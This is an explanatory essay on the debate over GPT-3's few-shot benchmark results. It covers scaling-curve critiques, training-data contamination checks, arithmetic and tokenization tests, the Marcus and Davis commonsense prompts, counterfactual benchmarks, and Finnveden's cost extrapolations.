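Where the gap did widen, the larger models' gains from examples came partly from learning the question format. The LAMBADA examples show that the answer is one word that ends the sentence. For WebQuestions, Brown and colleagues thought that the questions, or the style of their answers, might be unfamiliar to GPT-3. Examples could fix that without teaching the model new facts. Learning a format from a few examples is useful and arguably a modest form of inference, but it is different from solving a harder problem once the format is clear.

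### Where GPT-3 stayed weak

On the official SuperGLUE test, GPT-3 averaged 71.8 with 32 examples per task, compared with 89.0 for the best fine-tuned system. Its scores varied widely by task. On COPA, where the model picks the more likely cause or effect of an event, GPT-3 scored 92.0%, less than three points behind the best system. On WiC, where the model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 49.4%, no better than chance. Brown and colleagues tried several other phrasings of WiC, and none worked well.

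The weakness extended to other tasks that involve comparing two pieces of text. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. ANLI is a three-round version of this task, with questions that researchers selected because existing models got them wrong. Random guessing gets a third of the answers right, and all seven smaller GPT-3 models scored close to that, even with examples in the prompt.

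ANLI tests whether a model can decide what follows from a sentence, which is about as close to reasoning as the standard benchmarks of 2020 came. GPT-3 could barely do this from a prompt. The full model scored 40.2% on the third round, against 48.3% for the best fine-tuned system. Brown and colleagues featured that round in the main text and described the result as "signs of life". GPT-3 did worse on the other two rounds, which are reported in the appendix. It scored 36.8% on the first, against 73.8% for the best system, and 34.0% on the second, against 50.7%.

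GPT-3's reading comprehension results were also uneven. It did well on CoQA, where it could answer in its own words. On RACE, a set of multiple-choice questions from English exams, it got 46.8% of the high-school questions right, compared with 90.0% for the best system. On DROP, which requires counting and arithmetic based on a passage, it scored 36.5, compared with 89.1 for the best system. Brown and colleagues also noticed informally that GPT-3 had trouble with questions about everyday physics, such as whether cheese melts in the fridge. Yet it scored 82.8% on PIQA, a benchmark about how the physical world works, three points above the best fine-tuned system.

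Brown and colleagues offered one explanation that has little to do with size. GPT-3 processes text from left to right, so it has to process the first of two sentences without access to the second. Models such as Google's BERT learn by filling in missing words and can use the text on both sides of a gap, which may suit them better to tasks that involve looking back and comparing. If this is the reason, GPT-3's failure on WiC reflects the limits of left-to-right prediction more than the limits of learning from text in general, because BERT also learns by predicting text.

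A large version of BERT, fine-tuned on 125,000 SuperGLUE examples, averaged 69.0 on the benchmark. In Brown and colleagues' tests, GPT-3 needed fewer than eight examples per task to beat that average. GPT-3 needed far less labelled data, but that doesn't make its answers on ANLI or RACE more reliable.

### The dispute over flattening curves

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020), who works in machine learning and had fine-tuned GPT-2 on at least 11 collections of text, called the GPT-3 paper disappointing soon after it came out. One objection was that most of the benefit from examples on SuperGLUE comes from the first one. Brown and colleagues' scores for the full GPT-3 rise from 58.2 with no examples to 68.9 with one and 73.2 with 32. The first example added 10.7 points and the next 31 added 4.3, which looks more like recognising a task than gradually learning it.

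The more consequential objection came from nostalgebraist, in the discussion below the post on the web forum LessWrong, who sorted the curves in the paper's appendix into three groups. On many tasks, scores had mostly levelled off by 175 billion parameters, and the remaining gap to fine-tuned systems seemed unlikely to close. These tasks included WiC, ANLI, PIQA, OpenBookQA (science questions) and at least five of the six reading comprehension tests. On others, such as BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), the scores were too noisy to show a trend. The outlook was better on a third group, which included COPA, Winogrande and many of the translation tests. Brown and colleagues had plotted an average over 42 benchmarks that climbs steadily with model size, and nostalgebraist argued that it masks these differences.

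The published few-shot scores largely support the description. Each step in the table multiplies the number of parameters by ten or slightly more.

| Task | Points gained, 125 million to 1.3 billion | 1.3 billion to 13 billion | 13 billion to 175 billion | GPT-3's score | Best fine-tuned system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuAC (reading) | 12.6 | 6.7 | 3.4 | 44.3 | 74.4 |
| DROP (reading) | 12.7 | 6.7 | 4.2 | 36.5 | 89.1 |
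| RACE, middle school (reading) | 10.7 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 58.1 | 93.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 13.6 | 10.2 | 4.6 | 65.4 | 87.2 |
| COPA | 10.0 | 9.0 | 6.0 | 92.0 | 94.8 |
| Winogrande | 7.8 | 10.9 | 7.7 | 77.7 | 84.6 |

On the first two reading tests, the gain shrinks by roughly half or a little less at each step, although the scores are still far below the maximum. At that rate, no larger GPT-3 would catch the fine-tuned systems. PIQA fits the critique less well because, although its curve also flattens, GPT-3 no longer trailed the fine-tuned systems on that test.

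But the scaling laws predict this kind of flattening when models grow but the amount of text stays fixed. In the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, the part of the loss due to limited size falls by 0.39 nats over the first step in the table, 0.18 over the second and 0.09 over the third, so these drops also roughly halve each time. The part due to limited text stays at 0.25 because all eight models trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula comes from other training data, so the match is only suggestive. Still, the curves show the effect of increasing size alone, and they could flatten without the models being near the limit of what prediction can teach.

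Results from 2022 support this for RACE. On the high-school questions, Hoffmann and colleagues reported 71.6% for Gopher and 82.3% for Chinchilla, two base models trained only to predict text. They cautioned that GPT-3's 46.8% came from a different prompt format and was not comparable. Gopher and Chinchilla used the same format, and Chinchilla, a smaller model trained on more text with the same amount of computation, scored about 11 points higher. The gap on RACE, which had looked permanent in 2020, mostly closed within two years using models still trained by next-token prediction.

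Several people defended the GPT-3 paper in the discussion. Daniel Kokotajlo argued, as nostalgebraist summarised it, that the GPT-2 results had suggested a prediction about larger models and GPT-3 had confirmed it. Confirming a prediction is useful even if the result surprises nobody. Another commenter, dxu, argued more technically that a score that stays flat as models grow might mean the design is unsuited to the task, or that the model is still too small and the score will jump later. In dxu's reading, such jumps had already happened in arithmetic and on BoolQ, the third round of ANLI and several other tests.

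After going back to the graphs, nostalgebraist judged the supposed jumps indistinguishable from noise. Whether that is right depends partly on the size of each test. CB, one of the SuperGLUE tests on dxu's list, had 56 questions, so a rise from 66.1% to 82.1% is only nine more correct answers, and much of it could be luck. BoolQ had 3,270 questions, so chance variation in the questions would typically move a score by less than one point. Its few-shot scores were 70.3, 70.0 and 70.2 for the models with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, then 77.5 for the full GPT-3, so that jump is almost certainly real. The rise from 34.5% to 40.2% on the third round of ANLI is also several times the 1.2 points that Brown and colleagues estimated for random variation. At least some of dxu's examples are therefore sound, and on those tasks, flat scores among smaller models were a poor guide to how a larger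 model would perform.

A low score can also reflect a bad prompt. One commenter reported that Matt Brockman had closed half the gap on WiC just by rewriting the prompt. GPT-3 evidently had some ability to tell word senses apart that the original prompts didn't elicit. A few-shot score is therefore a lower limit on a model's ability, which may be much higher. This weakens the critique of the curves, but it supports nostalgebraist's complaint that few-shot tests are a poor way to find out what a model knows.

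Finally, nostalgebraist argued that fine-tuning would always be preferable in practice. In nostalgebraist's experience, spending a few days preparing labelled examples and fine-tuning a model on them gave better results than any approach without such data. Few-shot prompting saves that work, but the developer has to search for a good prompt instead, gets worse answers and must run a far larger model. By nostalgebraist's rough estimate, a GPT-style model needs about a hundred times as many parameters to match a fine-tuned BERT- or T5-style model.

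In making that forecast, nostalgebraist overlooked how much people value convenience. A later review of the post stood by most of its criticisms, but in it nostalgebraist admitted to having assumed that nobody would use few-shot prompting in practice, and to being surprised when OpenAI decided to sell access to GPT-3 as a service that customers operate through prompts. Prompting has since become the usual way to use a language model. But the models people prompt have normally been through post-training, a broader kind of fine-tuning, so the argument that a base model needs further training to make good use of its knowledge has held up better than the argument against prompts. The argument for further training is close to the middle camp's position. Even in 2020, nostalgebraist thought that GPT-2 had a real but noisy understanding of language and that fine-tuning was the better way to draw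 on it.

### Test questions in the training data

A model trained on much of the web may have seen the benchmark questions before, which researchers call contamination. Its scores could then reflect recall rather than ability. Brown and colleagues tried to prevent contamination by searching GPT-3's training text for any run of 13 words that also appeared in a benchmark, then removing each match along with 200 characters on either side. A bug caused the filter to miss some overlaps, particularly in long documents such as books. They discovered the bug only after training, when retraining would have cost too much.

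"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the paper that introduced GPT-3, also tested whether overlap between the benchmarks and the training data had inflated the model's scores. For each benchmark, it flagged every question that shared a run of words with the training data. For ordinary benchmarks, the run was 8 to 13 words long, depending on the length of the questions. The paper then rescored GPT-3 on only the unflagged questions, where the model should have done noticeably worse if it had been reciting remembered answers. The check flagged more than half of the questions in a quarter of the benchmarks, but in most cases the score hardly changed.

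| Benchmark | Questions flagged | Score on all questions | Score on unflagged questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd | 164 of 273 | 88.6 | 86.2 |
| PIQA | 526 of 1,838 | 82.3 | 79.3 |
| LAMBADA | 2,209 of 5,153 | 86.4 | 86.0 |
| TriviaQA | 1,390 of 7,993 | 71.2 | 71.3 |
| DROP | 8,898 of 9,536 | 36.5 | 29.5 |

Brown and colleagues marked GPT-3's Winograd and PIQA results with an asterisk because they were concerned about contamination. The main text of their paper says 45% of Winograd was flagged for possible overlap with the training data, but the counts in the appendix come to 60%. When they inspected the matches by hand, they found 132 of the 273 schemas in the training data, though in a different format from the test. For GPT-2, Radford and colleagues had found only eight genuine overlaps, one of which gave away the answer. Contamination was therefore far worse for GPT-3, but it can't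 account for much of the improvement, because GPT-3 scored 86.2% on the unflagged schemas, more than 15 points above GPT-2's score.

For PIQA, the check flagged 29% of the questions. The question writers had copied some material from web pages that were also in GPT-3's training data, although the answers were not public. A model 25 times smaller showed a similar drop on the unflagged questions. A small model can memorise much less, so Brown and colleagues suspected that the copied questions were easier, but could not prove it.

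Other flags were false alarms. Over 90% of the questions in DROP and two other reading tests matched the training data, but every match that Brown and colleagues inspected contained only the passage, not the questions or answers. The test supplies the passage anyway, so having it in the training data gives little help. Brown and colleagues left out the Children's Book Test and four tests based on Wikipedia because nearly all of their content was in the training data. GPT-2 had done well on several of these, but there are no GPT-3 scores to compare.

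The check rules out the simplest worry, that GPT-3 owed its scores to memorised test questions, but it is less precise than the small differences suggest. GPT-3's score on DROP was a fifth lower on the 638 unflagged questions, although no answers had leaked, presumably because those questions were of a different kind. Unflagged questions can also be easier for unrelated reasons, which would hide a real effect of memorisation. Brown and colleagues acknowledged this possibility but thought it unlikely, because so many benchmarks showed a change close to zero.

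Matching runs of words also finds only near-verbatim copies. It would miss a paraphrase or translation of a test question. It would also miss thousands of similar questions with their answers, from which a model could learn the usual form of a solution without being able to work one out.

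## Tests meant to separate reasoning from recall

Researchers can get around the limits of such searches by asking questions that are unlikely to appear in the training text. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on random sums, scrambled words and made-up words. Critics wrote short stories that take common sense to continue. Later researchers took problems that models could already solve and changed the numbers or the rules.

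### Random sums

Brown and colleagues generated ten sets of 2,000 random arithmetic problems, phrased as questions such as "What is 48 plus 76?" An answer counted only if it was exactly right. The few-shot prompts contained 50 solved problems. These are some of the full GPT-3's scores, in percent:

| Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 76.9 | 99.6 | 100 |
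| Three-digit addition | 34.2 | 65.5 | 80.2 |
| Four-digit addition | 4.0 | 14.0 | 25.5 |
| Five-digit addition | 0.7 | 3.5 | 9.3 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 19.8 | 27.4 | 29.2 |
| Two operations on three one-digit numbers | 9.8 | 14.3 | 21.3 |

The next-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, got two-digit addition and subtraction right only about half the time, and scored below 10% on every other arithmetic task. People disagree about what forecasters can conclude from such a jump in accuracy.

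The problems in the last row, typically like 9 × (7 + 5), stand out because each step is easy. GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers perfectly, yet it usually failed when it had to use one small result in a second calculation. The independent researcher Gwern Branwen's explanation, in *GPT 3*, is that the model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it writes, so it may not have enough for a problem with several dependent steps, even if it can do each step separately. Letting it write the steps out gets around this limit.

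To check whether GPT-3 was recalling sums from its training text, Brown and colleagues also searched the text for their three-digit problems in two common written forms. They found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. With so few matches, and a million possible three-digit additions, GPT-3 can't have got four in five right by recalling them in those forms. The two-digit result is weaker evidence, because the search did not cover those problems. There are only 10,000 possible two-digit additions, and a model could plausibly memorize most of them from 300 billion tokens.

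GPT-3's mistakes also suggested to Brown and colleagues that it was attempting the calculation, because it often failed to carry a 1. But a model that combined memorised one-digit sums would make the same mistake. Children learning column addition make it too, and most people would say they are calculating.

Searching the training text for whole problems also misses the effect of how often individual numbers appear in it. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022), Yasaman Razeghi and colleagues compared this frequency with models' accuracy on arithmetic. They used smaller open models, the largest with 6 billion parameters, because the training text was open too. The models were more accurate on common numbers. In some cases, accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of numbers than for the rarest tenth. A general procedure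 for multiplying should work equally well for 23 and 24, regardless of which appears more often in the text. Razeghi and colleagues concluded that researchers should check the effect of the training text before citing a score as evidence of reasoning.

The frequency effect could arise without recall, because a model may have learned more about the size and properties of common numbers, much as many people find it easier to multiply by 12 than by 13. But the effect makes the near-absence of exact matches in GPT-3's training data weaker evidence against recall than it seems.

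In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024), McCoy and colleagues also found the effect in o1, a later OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length. o1 did much better than earlier models, especially on rare variants of common tasks. But it was still more accurate, and used fewer reasoning tokens, when the task was common or the correct answer was a likely piece of text.

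### Why 50 examples?

If GPT-3 really was working the sums out, nostalgebraist saw two ways it could be doing so. It might have built a model of ordinary arithmetic from the numbers in its training text. Or it might have a general ability to follow formal rules, which would also let it learn an invented arithmetic in which the plus sign meant something else.

If GPT-3 can do only ordinary arithmetic, the examples in the prompt should hardly matter, because it has no other meaning of "plus" to rule out. Nobody who can add needs to see 50 sums first, and nostalgebraist asked what the fiftieth could add to the first 49. If GPT-3 has the general ability, examples would be useful, but that would be so remarkable in a model of text that the paper should have opened with it. Most likely, nostalgebraist thought, Brown and colleagues saw the examples as a cue for which of its existing skills GPT-3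 should use.

The scores on easy sums fit that reading. One example raised GPT-3's score on two-digit addition from 76.9% to 99.6%, and another 49 added 0.4 points. The scores on longer sums fit it less well. Going from one example to 50 nearly doubled the score on four-digit addition, although one example is enough to show that the task is to add. The extra examples may have helped GPT-3 keep to the format, treat the text as the kind in which answers are correct, or calculate better. The tests can't distinguish these explanations.

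Another of Branwen's experiments counts against a fully general ability. It tested GPT-3 on parity, a simple formal rule that classifies a string of binary digits by whether it contains an odd or even number of ones. No matter how many examples the prompt contained, GPT-3 learned nothing from them and gave the two answers almost exactly equal probability.

### Scrambled words, analogies and invented words

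To test unscrambling, Brown and colleagues distorted 10,000 common words of 5 to 14 letters, each in five ways. The few-shot prompts contained 100 examples.

| Distortion | Example | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters inserted between letters | s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n (succession) | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Middle scrambled, two letters fixed at each end | opoepnnt (opponent) | 8.9 | 25.9 | 39.7 |
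| Letters cycled | lyinevitab (inevitably) | 3.7 | 21.7 | 37.9 |
| Middle scrambled, one letter fixed at each end | criroptuon (corruption) | 2.3 | 8.6 | 15.1 |
| Letters reversed | stcejbo (objects) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

These tasks test learning from the prompt better than arithmetic does. Web pages rarely contain words mangled in these ways, and GPT-3 could barely do the tasks without examples, so it probably learned them from the prompt. When Brown and colleagues searched the training text for overlaps, they mostly found trivial cases such as palindromes, which read the same backwards.

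None of the eight models could reverse a word, which is odd if GPT-3 was learning rules. Reversal is the simplest of the five rules to state and always gives a single answer, whereas solving an anagram requires searching through possible words.

Brown and colleagues also collected 374 analogy questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam that dropped such questions in 2005. In each question, the test-taker sees a pair of words, such as "audacious" and "boldness", and picks which of five other pairs has the same relationship. GPT-3 scored 53.7% with no examples, 59.1% with one and 65.2% with several. College applicants averaged 57%, and guessing gives 20%. The full model beat the 13-billion-parameter one by more than 10 points. But much of the difficulty for people is vocabulary, and a model trained on a large part of the web has an enormous vocabulary, so GPT-3's lead over the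 applicants doesn't show that it was better at comparing relationships.

The smallest test used invented words. Brown and colleagues defined a nonexistent word and asked GPT-3 to use it in a sentence. Given that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, GPT-3 wrote of people who "screeghed at each other" before going out for ice cream. It inflected the new verb and used it in a plausible, if slightly awkward, scene. The test had six words. A person wrote the sentence for the first as an example, and GPT-3 wrote acceptable sentences for the other five. Brown and colleagues did not discard or retry any.

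nostalgebraist found this more remarkable than most of the paper's other results and was puzzled that it got so little attention. Developmental linguists use similar tests with children, and earlier language models had struggled with them. Five sentences are too few to measure a success rate or to show how it changes with model size, and Brown and colleagues had measured both on some 40 less interesting tasks.

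### How tokens distort the tests

GPT-3 receives tokens, not individual letters or digits, and the tokens divide numbers inconsistently. In *bpe blues +*, nostalgebraist worked out how the GPT-2 tokeniser handles every number up to 9999. GPT-3 kept the same style of tokeniser. Each one- or two-digit number is a single token. Among three-digit numbers, 45% are one token and the rest are two, split after either the first or the second digit. For example, 485 becomes "48" and "5", while 495 becomes "4" and "95".

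To add those two numbers, a model has to treat "48" as tens and "4" as hundreds, but the tokens don't indicate place value. Longer numbers are also split inconsistently. The tokeniser keeps 2500 whole, but splits 3500 into "35" and "00", and 4500 into "4" and "500". This splitting may account for part of GPT-3's steep decline on longer sums.

The effect of notation can be very large, as Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, showed with two later OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The tokeniser for these models is more regular and cuts every long number into groups of three digits, but it starts from the left. In the sum 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, the model sees

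830|208|0 + 352|945|6 = 118|315|36

so the groups in the answer don't line up with the groups above them. Commas force the division to start from the right:

8|302|080 + 3|529|456 = 11|831|536

Writing numbers with commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers from 75.6% to 97.8%, and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. The prompts included eight examples.

Singh and Strouse ruled out two other explanations for why commas help. A dollar or hash sign in the same positions worked about as well, so the benefit doesn't depend on commas being common in real text. Adding tokens without realigning the digits did not help, so the benefit doesn't come from extra computation. Without commas, GPT-3.5 did well when the answer had as many digits as one of the numbers being added, but its accuracy fell to about 8% when the answer was a digit longer. The number of carries made no clear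 difference, although more carries make a sum harder for people.

These results complicate both sides of the argument about reasoning. GPT-3.5 plainly had a workable method of addition, despite its failures on numbers without commas. Those failures followed fixed patterns, which points to a flawed procedure rather than guesswork. But a person who understands addition does not need commas, and GPT-3.5 converted numbers to the better grouping, and then added them correctly, only when asked to convert them.

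Tokenization also makes word puzzles harder, because a scrambled word breaks into different tokens from the original. GPT-3 may have done best at removing inserted characters because the punctuation separates the letters, so the model receives them one at a time. Branwen found that anagrams seemed to become easier for GPT-3 with a space between letters, and reports that Matt Brockman, in thousands of trials, improved its arithmetic several-fold by using commas. Large models can partly overcome the problem. Liu and colleagues, quoted in *The "spelling miracle"*, found that sufficiently large models infer spelling from web text, although they never receive the letters directly.

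### The Marcus and Davis prompts

In August 2020, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, published a test of whether GPT-3 understands the situations it writes about, something random sums can't show. They wrote the beginnings of short stories and had GPT-3 continue them. In the best-known example, someone with a bad cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, sniffs it, smells nothing and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a lawyer's suit is stained, and GPT-3 sent the lawyer to court in a bathing suit.

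Marcus and Davis, in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, concluded that the model learns how words relate to one another and nothing about the world. In their view, GPT-3 wrote of a death because similar words often follow descriptions of someone drinking a liquid they can't smell. GPT-2 had made the same kinds of mistake, and they thought a hundred times more data had helped only a bit.

The full record is less one-sided than the article. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) lists 157 tests, scored as 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. Marcus and Davis call these totals "essentially meaningless", and their way of choosing prompts supports that description. OpenAI had not given them access to GPT-3, so they first tried their prompts on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a version of it, and dropped every prompt that the game handled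 well, without keeping count. A colleague with access, Douglas Summers-Stay, then ran the remaining prompts on GPT-3 itself.

The selection makes the tally useless as a measure of how often GPT-3 fails. But if AI Dungeon and GPT-3 had behaved identically, GPT-3 should have failed on every surviving prompt, and it succeeded on nearly half. Branwen points out that AI Dungeon was a poor substitute for GPT-3 because its developers had trained its model further on adventure stories.

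Other objections concern the scoring. In one prompt, a diner with no spoon tries to drink soup using eyeglasses, and GPT-3 continued the story by having the diner borrow a neighbour's spoon. Marcus and Davis marked this as a failure because nobody does that in a restaurant. nostalgebraist replied that nobody drinks soup with eyeglasses either, and that a surreal continuation is the right prediction for a surreal story. Nothing in the prompts identifies them as a test rather than a story. When a story dwells on someone's inability to smell a drink, that detail usually matters to the plot, often because the drink is poisoned.

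Chance also affected the results. Marcus and Davis ran most prompts twice, once with GPT-3 always choosing the most probable token and once with some randomness. One prompt describes a child whose mother was in Barcelona and whose father was in Tokyo at the time of the birth. GPT-3 correctly placed the birth in Barcelona without randomness but chose Tokyo with it. Such a failure doesn't show that the model lacked the right answer, because random sampling can produce any answer that has some probability.

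Branwen concludes from such cases that one good answer can prove that a model has some knowledge, but a bad answer can't prove that it doesn't. Marcus and Davis had already found a wording, with instructions and two options, that got GPT-3 to call the juice mixture safe, but they argued that a user can't know in advance which wording will work. Branwen's rule is sound if the question is whether GPT-3 had learned that grape juice is harmless. Marcus and Davis are right that a model whose answer depends on such accidents of phrasing is not a dependable reasoner, whatever it has learned. Their further claim, that the model learns nothing about the world, does not follow from this.

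### Failures that later models passed

The blogger Scott Alexander returned to Marcus's examples in *My Bet* (June 2022). He described a cycle in which critics find tasks that supposedly require true intelligence, a bigger pattern-matcher solves them, and the critics find new ones. He tried a newer version of GPT-3 on nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed and counted five to seven successes, depending on how strictly one marks them. On six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, the newer version scored four and a half points.

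Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, accepted that the models had improved but saw "zero qualitative change", because they still had no model of the world and new examples could still easily make them fail. Marcus and Davis then reran their whole collection. *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (Davis and Marcus, 2022) reports that the newer version succeeded on 40 of 80 prompts, or 50%, compared with 45% in 2020. The bizarre digressions had mostly gone, but some answers had got worse. For example, when asked how many frogs are on a log after two of six leave and three more join, the original GPT-3 correctly answered seven, but the newer version answered five.

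They also pointed out that Alexander retested only failures, so his test could detect improvement but not decline. Since answers vary from run to run, even an unchanged model would seem to improve on such a test. The rerun is also an unreliable measure of progress, because its samples are so small that a difference of five points could easily be chance.

Neither isolated the effect of scale, because the newer GPT-3 was a version that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, and that training could explain its successes. Comparing GPT-2 with the original GPT-3 isolates scale better. The LessWrong post *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning* reports that GPT-3 handled well all the prompts GPT-2 had failed in Marcus's tests, and notes that Branwen had already obtained the same result more thoroughly. Branwen's demonstrations used GPT-3 without further training. These informal trials used only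 a few prompts and also retested only failures, but they suggest that more pretraining alone removed many of the errors.

*GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* (2023), a post on the same forum, reports that GPT-4 correctly answered all 15 prompts Alexander had used. Some commenters suspected that OpenAI had included the examples in GPT-4's training. Others pointed out that the published articles mostly contain GPT-3's wrong answers, so training on them should not teach a model the right ones. One commenter reworded a couple of the prompts, and GPT-4 did just as well. Rewording is a good way to check whether a model is recalling answers to the original prompts, though this check was small.

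Alexander and Marcus disagreed mainly about what to infer from the failures. Alexander noted that each GPT had solved more problems than the one before and saw no reason why the trend should stop short of human ability. He also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3. People don't conclude from a child's mistakes that the child lacks a faculty for modelling the world. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus called the failures evidence but not proof, and put the probability that AI would need a fundamentally new approach at 90%, compared with Alexander's 60%. Asked what even a "GPT-10" would fail at without new ideas, Marcus named following whole novels and films well enough to answer subtle questions about the characters' motives.

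Particular failures have steadily disappeared, which weakens the case that they show a permanent limit, but this matters less to the question of how people think. In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters …*, the psychologist Steven Pinker treats the prompts as tests of the hypothesis that human language works the way GPT-3 does. A later model that avoids the mistakes might still work differently from a mind, as an aeroplane flies differently from a bird.

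Davis (2022) collected more failures in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, and describes them as "somewhat cherry-picked". A more systematic approach is to use experiments that psychologists designed for people. Binz and Schulz, in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, found that GPT-3 did as well as people or better on problems posed as short scenarios, and made decent decisions from descriptions of gambles. But small changes to the scenarios could cause serious errors. Many of the originals appear in textbooks, so succeeding on them but failing on altered versions is more direct evidence of recall than a single strange answer is.

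### Changed rules and reworded problems

One way to test whether a model is reasoning or recalling is to compare its results on an original problem and an altered version. Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues did this in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), using 11 tasks under both the usual rules and unfamiliar ones. One task, addition in base 9, resembles the invented arithmetic that nostalgebraist had in mind in 2020. In base 10, 27 + 62 is 89, but in base 9, where a column carries at nine, the answer is 100. The method is the same, but far fewer web pages contain the base 9 result. Other tasks involved chess with the knights and bishops swapped at the start, and a version of the programming language Python that numbers the items in a list from one instead of zero.

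GPT-4 and the other models usually did better than chance under the new rules but consistently and substantially worse than under the familiar ones. Wu and colleagues included simple checks that the models had understood each change, so misreading the instructions can't explain the whole gap. People would also be slower and less accurate in base 9, at least at first, so a gap alone does not show that a model is reciting. The result doesn't fit either of nostalgebraist's explanations neatly, because the models had some ability that carried over to new rules, but much of their skill still depended on the familiar ones.

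*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, applies the same idea to GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school word problems. They turned 100 of its questions into templates and filled in new names and numbers to make 50 versions of each. Accuracy varied between versions and tended to fall when the numbers changed. It fell only slightly for the strongest models, so they had not just memorised the benchmark's answers.

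A further test added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer, such as a remark that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average. Many models subtracted the five. Accuracy fell by as much as 65 percentage points, and by about 17 for o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1. Part of the drop may come from a reasonable reading of the question. As Branwen had observed of GPT-3, writers rarely mention details that don't matter, so it makes sense for a model that predicts text to treat every detail as important. School pupils make the same mistake. But subtracting the small kiwis still gives the wrong total, and a solver who pictured the situation would notice that they still count.

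A model may solve a problem whose numbers have been changed by applying a method it has memorised. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang and colleagues, 2025) edited 279 of the hardest problems in a competition mathematics benchmark so that each looked almost the same but the original method no longer worked. Accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points for o1-mini, a smaller relative of o1, and by about 13 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Both models had been trained to reason at length, and both still solved most of the altered problems. Some of their errors came from applying the familiar method without checking whether it still worked.

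## Forecasts made by extending the curves

Tests of existing models can't show what a larger one would do, but the scores of Brown and colleagues' eight models formed curves that anyone could extend to make a guess. Within about a year, one forecaster had estimated the cost of bringing benchmark scores near their ceiling, and another had predicted in words what larger models would be like.

### From eight models to a price

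In December 2020 Lukas Finnveden, in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, turned the GPT-3 scores into a forecast in four steps.

Finnveden first put the benchmarks on a common scale, where 0 is the score from guessing and 1 is the highest score that seemed achievable. Where researchers had measured human performance, Finnveden set the maximum about five points above it. Suppose guessing gets 25% on a test and people get 90%. A model that scores 60% then gets (60 − 25) / (95 − 25) = 0.5 on the common scale. Finnveden sorted the benchmarks into 11 categories and gave each category equal weight. In OpenAI's average, ten arithmetic tests had made the line curve sharply upwards at the end, and equal weighting removed much of that curve.

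The second step is to plot the scores against loss instead of model size. All eight models were trained on 300 billion tokens, a very large amount for the small ones, which made them unusually good for their size. Extending a plot against size would therefore understate how much a well-trained larger model would gain. Using loss assumes that two models with equal loss do equally well on the benchmarks, whether they reached that loss through more parameters or more text.

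The third step fits two kinds of curve, with the loss on a logarithmic scale. On a straight line, scores keep rising at the same rate, which Finnveden thought too optimistic above 90%. A logistic curve is S-shaped, steepest at the halfway point and flatter towards the ceiling. Finnveden preferred it as a middle guess but suspected that it would flatten too early. He did not fit a separate curve to ANLI because its scores had barely risen above chance.

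The last step converts loss into size and cost. From one of Kaplan and colleagues' laws, Finnveden derived the cheapest combination of parameters N and tokens D that reaches a loss L:

N ≈ 1.35 × 10¹⁴ / L^13.2

D ≈ 4.24 × 10¹³ / L^9.71

Training takes 6ND operations, and a dollar bought about 2.4 × 10¹⁷ of them in 2020. The formulas give these figures:

| Budget at 2020 prices | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss, nats per token |
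|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 8 trillion | 5 trillion | 1.24 |
| $100 billion | 110 trillion | 36 trillion | 1.02 |
| $1 trillion | 410 trillion | 97 trillion | 0.92 |

Finnveden concluded that scores near the ceiling would take at least a thousand times GPT-3's compute, costing about $1 billion. An increase of 100,000 to a million times, costing $100 billion to $1 trillion, would more likely than not be enough. Better methods might cut the cost by a factor of ten, and cheaper hardware might cut it by another factor of ten within a decade.

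The losses in the last column are well below 1.69, Hoffmann and colleagues' later estimate of the floor. The two sets of losses are not directly comparable because they come from different text and different tokens, but a law without a floor must eventually predict losses that are too low. Finnveden had allowed for this, and expected benchmark scores to keep rising with compute even if the loss began to level off. That was a guess about how loss relates to ability, and it could not be tested with the eight models.

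Finnveden thought a model scoring near the ceiling on these benchmarks could easily be adapted to customer service, scheduling, routine programming and similar work, but probably could not do most human jobs. No score on them would give much direct evidence that a model could make long-term plans or produce new scientific ideas.

### Checks against PaLM, PaLM-2 and GPT-4

Google's PaLM, published in April 2022, was a good test of the forecasts because it was built much like GPT-3 but on a larger scale, with 540 billion parameters and 780 billion training tokens. In *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022), Finnveden plotted its scores on the old graph without refitting the curves. The average score was on trend. SuperGLUE was above its curve, and ANLI, on which GPT-3 had shown little ability, improved greatly. Common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension were on trend, while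 factual questions, Winograd schemas and sentence completion were below it.

Finnveden did not read much into the match on the average, because the weighting of the categories was arbitrary. Google had also had two years to improve its methods. If those improvements helped, PaLM should have beaten a curve drawn through 2020 models, so only matching it was slightly disappointing.

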